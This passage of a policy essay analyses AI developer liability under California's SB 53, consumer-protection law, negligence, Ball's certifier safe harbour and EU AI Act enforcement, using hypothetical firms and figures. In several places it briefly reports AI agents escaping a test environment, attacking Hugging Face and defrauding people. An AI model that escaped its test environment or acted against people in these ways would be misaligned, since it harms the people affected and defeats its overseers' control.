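The maximum penalties help explain why. Suppose Osprey's published framework promises 12 tests and Osprey skips one. Under SB 53, it would owe at most $1 million if the omission counted as one violation. If its advertisements had also told ten million Californians that it ran all 12, California could call this a deceptive practice and ask for up to $2,500 for each person the advertisements reached, or $25 billion. Even though the promise was precise, SB 53's cap would not apply to the deceptive-practice claim.

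The protection for good faith has a similar gap because it is an exception only to SB 53's own ban on misleading statements. California's Unfair Competition Law does not generally require the state to prove that a company intended to deceive. A developer that was honestly mistaken about its compliance could therefore owe nothing under SB 53 and still face a much larger claim under the Unfair Competition Law. It could argue that legislators meant the exception to protect it under both laws, but the clause preserving other duties would make that argument difficult.

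A safety law can strengthen or weaken a general claim. In negligence cases, courts usually treat compliance with a safety statute as evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. They can treat a breach as evidence of carelessness, or even as proof of it. The figures below are again based on Osprey's dispute with one state, in which its exposure was $2.5 billion and a trial would cost it $250 million even if it won. The changes in its chance of losing are invented.

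| Situation | Osprey's chance of losing | State's minimum | Osprey's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety law | 10% | $240 million | $500 million |
| Osprey followed its framework | 6% | $140 million | $400 million |
| Osprey broke its framework | 20% | $490 million | $750 million |
| Only the safety law applies, and Osprey owes $3 million | Certain | −$7 million | $253 million |

Following the framework saves Osprey up to $100 million, which is a benefit of having a clear duty. Breaking it costs Osprey up to $250 million, nearly all of it because of the general law. The threat of a large penalty disappears only in the last row. Osprey would still pay a great deal to avoid a trial, but a trial over whether it published a document or ran a promised test should also cost much less than one over reasonable care.

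A developer has little reason to weaken its framework to avoid a $1 million penalty, but it has a much stronger reason if a detailed promise could raise its chance of losing a $2.5 billion case from 10 to 20 per cent. Legislators therefore cannot remove the incentive to promise less just by keeping the safety law's own penalties low.

The state laws displace little other law. SB 53 overrides city and county rules specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. Neither law bars a county from bringing a public nuisance case under state law, as two Ohio counties did against pharmacies. Illinois can treat a developer as complying with all of SB 315 if the developer meets a federal standard at least as strict on reporting and audits. California and New York can do the same only for incident reports. In all three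 states, this protects the developer only from liability under the safety law.

Congress could go further, since a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. Pozza and colleagues note that the Trump administration wants a comprehensive federal law to replace differing state laws. But according to Transformer, none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A developer that complied with any of the proposals could therefore still face enforcement by the same state attorneys general.

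Even a federal licence might not protect a developer from state-law claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company under state law even though federal regulators had approved the drug's warning label. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it had barred a patient's claims over an approved medical device because Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for such devices. A developer with an approved model would want a similar clause that also named general consumer protection and nuisance claims, because a ban on state "AI laws" might not cover a statute that never mentions AI.

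Such a clause would have a serious drawback if the federal law only required developers to follow their own frameworks. In the example of the missing third test, negligence and consumer protection law let a court ask whether Osprey should have run that test. If Congress displaced those laws and put no safety standard in their place, Osprey could write a weak framework, follow it exactly, and owe nothing for the disaster.

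## Why lawmakers write broad duties, and how settlement pressure can be limited

If a developer only has to follow its own published rules, it can skip an obvious safety test that those rules don't require and owe nothing for the disaster that follows. Legislators write broad duties mainly to close gaps like this. But someone still has to decide what the broad words mean, and cases usually settle before a court does.

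### Why standards suit new technology

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually cost more to create, because officials have to decide their content in advance, while standards cost more to use, because every company that plans around one and every court that applies it has to work out what it means for the facts at hand. Rules therefore make sense when many people do the same thing often, and standards when the conduct is rare or takes many forms.

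Suppose a detailed rule on safety testing would cost a state $10 million more to research and write than a standard of "reasonable care". Under the standard, each company spends an extra $200,000 on legal advice, and each case that reaches court costs an extra $2 million. If the law covers ten frontier developers and two cases reach court, the standard adds $6 million and is the cheaper choice. If it covers 5,000 companies with chatbots and ten cases reach court, the standard adds $1.02 billion, and the state should write the rule.

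European law roughly fits this pattern. Since August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Thousands of companies can follow that rule without much legal advice. The few companies with the most advanced models have a much more general duty to reduce risk.

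A simple rule can cover too much or too little. If every model had to pass the same 12 tests, a harmless translation model would have to pass them too, while a biology model might need a thirteenth. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from the choice between rules and standards. A judge could apply a standard very crudely, and legislators could write a different list of tests for each kind of model, though a more detailed rule takes more work to write.

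Rules for AI also go out of date quickly, so a state might have to spend the $10 million again every year or two. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds for advanced models would have missed the first reasoning models, which were plainly at the frontier but owed much of their ability to extra training after the main run. Developers can also work around a rule. If the law names 12 tests, Osprey can train a model to pass them without making it much safer. A duty of reasonable care would still cover the dangers that the tests missed.

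Ramakrishnan defends negligence for similar reasons in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Negligence can cover a developer that lets thieves copy a model, uses a risky model internally, or gives a dangerous model to the wrong customer. Product liability mostly concerns goods a company sells, and OpenAI had not sold anyone the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Negligence also lets a court consider benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose Osprey could release a model that finds security flaws. Osprey would earn $50 million, the public would gain $300 million from safer software, and criminals would cause $100 million of harm despite reasonable safeguards. If Osprey had to pay for all the harm, it would lose $50 million on the release, so it wouldn't release the model. Under negligence, it could release the model with those safeguards and owe nothing, and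 society would be $250 million better off.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law needs some changes, though. If an AI sales agent cheats a customer, the customer may have no negligence claim, because existing negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to require reasonable care to prevent agents from doing things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. This would make the broad duty somewhat clearer, since courts already know what counts as fraud.

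Another proposed change would let a plaintiff reach a jury by showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, without separate evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan notes that having to find such evidence lowers the settlements injured people can get. Removing that requirement would help them, but it would also increase settlement pressure by making it harder for a careful developer to end a weak case early.

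### What settlements do to a standard

A standard saves legislators work by leaving courts to decide what the duty requires. When Osprey settles, it has paid lawyers to argue about reasonable care, but no judge has explained what reasonable care required. The next developer then has to pay for the same argument. The public bears the higher cost of applying a standard without getting the precedent that would make later cases cheaper.

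Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule they can easily understand than a standard whose content is decided later. Some of the harm under an unclear standard therefore comes from companies that would have obeyed a clear rule.

Ball notes that most tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, and concludes that almost none produce a precedent. That conclusion is a little too strong, because judges can explain the law when they rule on a motion to dismiss, as the judge did in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI. But such a ruling decides whether a claim can go ahead, and seldom determines how much care was enough.

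Suppose 40 suits about chatbots for teenagers end over the next ten years, and in 5 per cent of them courts decide how much care was enough. Developers would have two rulings, and the second might concern a model that nobody uses any more. Precedents go out of date just as rules do, so AI developers would have less guidance than drivers have, even if many more cases went to trial.

Published settlements provide some of the missing guidance. Heron can learn from Meta's agreement how accurate an age check must be to satisfy dozens of attorneys general, and copying the terms would probably make those officials less likely to sue. But such terms do little to show what the law requires, as the judges in *Wyndham* recognised. Character.AI's settlements with families are even less useful to other developers because the terms are secret. Officials could make settlements more informative with little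 extra work by stating which terms they think the law requires and which ones the company accepted as part of the bargain.

Industry custom can help too, especially now that California makes large developers publish their safety frameworks. If four of Osprey's five rivals run a certain test, Osprey's lawyers will tell it to do the same. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof, as in the tugboat case. Custom can also be too strict. If each developer copies its most cautious rival, the usual precautions can grow every year without any court requiring them.

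### Guidance, time to correct and smaller penalties

Most proposed remedies weaken only some steps in the critics' argument, and each could make the public less safe.

| Remedy | Steps it mainly weakens | Main cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Official guidance and advance rulings | Unclear duty, overcompliance | Officials may approve something dangerous |
| Time to correct a breach | Cost of refusing to settle | Companies can wait until they are caught |
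| Penalty caps and fixed counting units | Discretion, cost of refusing | A large company may find a breach worth the price |
| A single enforcer | Discretion, cost of refusing | Nobody steps in if it fails to act |
| Closer court review of settlements | Discretion, law left undecided | Reforms start later |
| Safe harbour | Unclear duty, cost of refusing, overcompliance | Weak requirements protect careless developers |

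Guidance works best when it contains examples and binds the officials who issue it. An attorney general could announce that a homework chatbot's filter is good enough if it catches 95 of 100 standard test questions. Heron, whose filter catches 97 per cent, could then stop worrying about that part of its duty. Colorado's promise to concentrate on "egregious" violations gave companies much less certainty.

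In an advance ruling, an agency tells one company whether one plan would be lawful. The Justice Department has offered such opinions on foreign bribery since 1980. It must answer within 30 days, and a favourable opinion creates a presumption that the conduct is lawful. Companies have asked for only a few dozen, probably in part because asking means describing a doubtful deal to a prosecutor. AI developers would face the same problem, and they might also be unwilling to wait 30 days before a release. If officials misjudged a model, their approval would protect the developer while the model did harm. A ruling should therefore cover only the facts the developer disclosed and end when those facts change.

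Some laws give a company time to correct a breach before the state can sue. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, allows 60 days. A correction period also helps when the duty is vague, because the state has to tell the company what it thinks is wrong. Heron might learn that the state objects to its missing age check before it owes any penalty. But no judge will have ruled that the check is necessary, and Heron may install it only because that costs less than arguing.

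A correction period also weakens the incentive to comply from the start. If Heron can avoid any penalty by acting within 60 days of a letter, it can put off spending $9 million on precautions until the letter comes. In the meantime, a teenager could follow the chatbot's advice and suffer an injury that no later correction can undo. Legislators could limit the correction period to late reports and incomplete documents, where delay does little damage, and exclude physical harm, deliberate deception and repeated breaches.

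A penalty cap limits how much an official can threaten, though it doesn't reduce the cost of a trial. Fixing the unit for counting violations has a similar effect. If Texas law counted violations by user, Heron's maximum penalty would be $5 million, and an official could not begin negotiations at $200 million by counting messages.

A company can profit from breaking the law if the cap on penalties is too low. If Osprey saves $50 million by skipping safety tests and can owe at most $10 million, it comes out ahead even if the state catches it every time. Legislators could avoid this by setting the maximum at, say, three times the harm or the profit from the violation, whichever is higher. A court would then have to estimate both figures, which would make the penalty fairer but harder to predict.

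### One enforcer, and judges who look closer

If one official brought a single case instead of eight officials bringing independent ones, Osprey's chance of losing at least once would fall from 57 per cent to 10 per cent. Osprey would also pay for only one defence, and only one office would interpret the duty. But if that office could seek the whole country's penalties at once, Osprey would have everything at stake in one trial, which is the situation that worried Posner in the haemophilia case.

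A single enforcer can also be too lenient, or change its mind, as the FTC did about Rytr. When several states can sue, one can act after another has decided not to, as New Mexico did against Meta. Legislators could keep some of that protection by letting any state join a case but requiring the states that join to sue together in one court.

Closer review of settlements would most directly address the complaint that courts never say what the law means. Federal antitrust law already has a version of this. Since 1974 the government has had to publish and explain a proposed civil antitrust settlement and take public comments for 60 days before a judge decides whether it is in the public interest. Judges have very rarely rejected one. A judge reviewing a deal with Osprey could also ask whether the state's allegations, if true, would amount to a violation of the law.

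That question is hard to answer well when both sides want the deal approved, as in *Fokker*. Review also takes time. If the judge had spent six months on Meta's agreement, the limits on teenagers' use would have started later. Many critics of lenient corporate deals also want closer review, but for the opposite reason, so judges would hear from people who thought Osprey was paying too little as well as people who thought it was paying too much.

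The parties could also settle how much Osprey would pay under each outcome and let a court decide the legal question. Osprey and the state could agree that Osprey will pay $100 million if a court accepts the state's reading of "reasonable care" on agreed facts, and $10 million if it does not. Osprey would avoid the risk of a $2.5 billion penalty, and other developers would get a ruling. The state might still prefer an ordinary settlement if it expected to lose, because the precedent would weaken its position in later cases.

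### Ball's private certifiers

A safe harbour protects companies that take specified steps. It gives them the certainty of a rule, while a standard still applies to everyone else. Ball, who worked with the policy group Fathom, proposes one for frontier developers. A government commission would license several private certifiers. Each would publish its own safety and security requirements and conduct annual audits of the developers it certifies. Developers could choose a certifier or decline to take part. A certified developer would not be liable in tort for harm its customers cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

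Ball compares AI models with telephone and electricity networks. A phone company does not have to compensate people when a customer defrauds them over its lines. The comparison is weaker when the model carries out much of the fraud itself. An AI agent might write the lies, choose the victims and make the calls. Ball acknowledges that many industries with this protection are heavily regulated.

The effect on settlements depends on the kind of protection. Suppose criminals use Osprey's agent to defraud thousands of people, who then sue Osprey for $2.5 billion. A full trial would cost Osprey $250 million, including lost business, even if it won. Osprey's chances of losing in this example are invented.

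| Protection | Chance of losing | Cost of contesting the case | Most Osprey would pay to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $250 million | $500 million |
| The certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care | 4% | $250 million | $350 million |
| Full protection, but a gross negligence claim goes to trial | 1% | $250 million | $275 million |
| Full protection, and a judge dismisses the case at the start | 0% | $5 million | $5 million |

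Ball considers full protection the best incentive to join but discusses weaker versions. One would offer only a presumption of reasonable care, and another would reduce or end the protection above a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. In the Osprey example, the protection helps the company mostly by ending the case early. If the victims could get to trial just by alleging gross negligence, Osprey might still pay $275 million. Legislators could require victims to produce some evidence first, but victims seldom have any before they see the company's files.

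Ball's scheme would do little about the state suits described earlier because it leaves consumer protection law and other statutes in place. It also leaves developers liable for harm from their own use of a model. For example, it would not protect a developer whose model escapes from a test environment and defrauds strangers, which is close to what happened at OpenAI a year later. The scheme might help OpenAI against a negligence claim over the Florida State University shooting, though lawyers would still argue about what counts as "misuse". A teenager who asks Heron's chatbot for dieting tips is using it as Heron intended, but it is less clear whether a teenager who gives a false age to get them is misusing it.

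Developers would also have a reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since every certificate brings the same legal protection. To counter this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer that certifier had approved would then lose protection. If Heron and Osprey used the same lax certifier and it missed a serious danger in Heron's model, Osprey could lose its protection too, so it would have a reason to choose a stricter certifier.

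This threat works only if developers believe the commission would carry it out. If one certifier had approved four of the five largest developers, a commission might well hesitate to revoke its licence, because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The history of private checking also gives some reason to doubt that fear of losing their reputations keeps certifiers strict. Enron paid Arthur Andersen to audit its accounts, and before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. A certifier that had to deposit a large bond, and would forfeit it for negligence, would have a more immediate reason to be strict.

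Industry capture is a related problem, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for frontier developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring certifiers' staff to sell such shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The commission could not write broad rules, so lobbyists would have less to ask for, but the commission would also have few options short of revoking a licence. Ball took much of the idea from an article by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and discloses that the scheme would cover Anthropic.

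Victims who can't find the criminal or can't collect from him lose most directly. Ball observes that only about half of the money in tort litigation reaches victims, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. A similar fund could pay victims who can't recover from the criminal, but the outline of the certification scheme does not include one.

A clear advantage of certification over liability alone is that an independent certifier could check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to make such checks, and warns that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new dangers. For certification to avoid this problem, the certifier must be able to see bad results without disclosing them to future plaintiffs. Ramakrishnan would also keep negligence liability, so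 both proposals include advance checks but differ on what a developer should get for passing them.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act combines a broad duty with a voluntary code that explains how to meet it. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The Act's definition of systemic risk, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". A developer could reasonably ask whether that covers a model that makes students lazier, and how much mitigation is enough.

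Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies and others, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter, which applies only to the most advanced models, calls for developers to set up a framework for finding and reducing risks, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The final version replaced some vague wording, such as "reasonable endeavours", with more prescriptive obligations, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

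Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, but it does not give immunity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains how the Commission treats developers that sign and those that don't, and the Act governs fines.

| | Developer that signs | Developer that does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Can rely on following the code | Must use other adequate means, such as a comparison of its measures with the code |
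| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether it follows the code | It may get more requests for information and access to its models |
| Early gaps | The Commission promised to treat them as good faith soon after signing | No similar promise |
| Fines | Same maximum, but the Commission must consider commitments made in the code | Same maximum |

Under the Act, a developer is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Following the code creates no such presumption, and developers can rely on it only until a harmonised standard appears. A developer benefits only from the chapters it signs and can withdraw its signature at any time. The code does not protect developers from other laws, such as data protection law.

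Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses may have to compare its own measures with the code anyway, so the code becomes the benchmark for everyone. The Commission can also give a code "general validity" across the EU, according to the text at ai-act-law.eu. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that, when the first signatories appeared, the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. It also reported that companies that signed expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Those expected benefits are a legitimate incentive if following the code makes models safer, but they also put pressure on developers to sign.

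The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the other chapters of "overreach", according to TechInformed. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties" and goes far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). A detailed code can create new doubts, because each added obligation has to be interpreted and a company might meet the law without meeting the code. But Meta also had a commercial interest in lighter regulation, and by not signing, it still faced the Act's broader uncertainty.

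### Fines, commitments and the first requests

The Act caps fines according to a company's size, not the number of violations. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Osprey had a turnover of €10 billion, its largest possible fine would be €300 million. The cap is much harsher for a small company, since a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could still be fined €15 million.

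Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, calculates that a fine of 3 per cent of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. That is less than a tenth of the $219 billion that a judge in New Mexico initially calculated for Meta's violations in that small state alone.

The European Commission can impose a fine itself, whereas an American state has to persuade a court. The Commission must first show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can appeal the fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it, so appealing carries some risk for a developer with a weak case.

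Having to withdraw a model may be a greater threat to a developer than a fine. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. If Osprey earned €5 million a day from a model in Europe, a 60-day withdrawal would cost it €300 million, as much as the maximum fine, and the cap on fines would not limit that loss.

Before asking for such measures, the Commission's AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to European competition law, in which companies promise to change their conduct and the Commission closes the case without finding that they broke the law. The procedure could make a dangerous model safer within weeks, but it could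 also leave the meaning of "mitigate" unclear, just as an American consent order leaves the meaning of "reasonable care" unclear.

The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models, although national authorities enforce most of the Act's other rules. Christoph expects this to avoid the delays and inconsistency of data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce. But if the AI Office does too little, no national authority can easily take over. Christoph describes the office's team for the most advanced models as small and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

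The Commission's power to enforce these duties began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29 and describes two groups of requests. One covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

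In October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It had not named them, and receiving a request does not mean a company has broken the law. No fine or binding commitment under these powers appears to have become public by early December. Developers who released a model before August 2025 have longer to comply, so some of the best-known models are not yet a full test of the Act.

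OpenAI signed the code about a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so signing did not guarantee a secure test environment. However, the Commission had no power to fine the company at the time. EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen has said that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. If the Commission accepts binding commitments over a similar escape, other developers will need to know which of the promised precautions the Act required.
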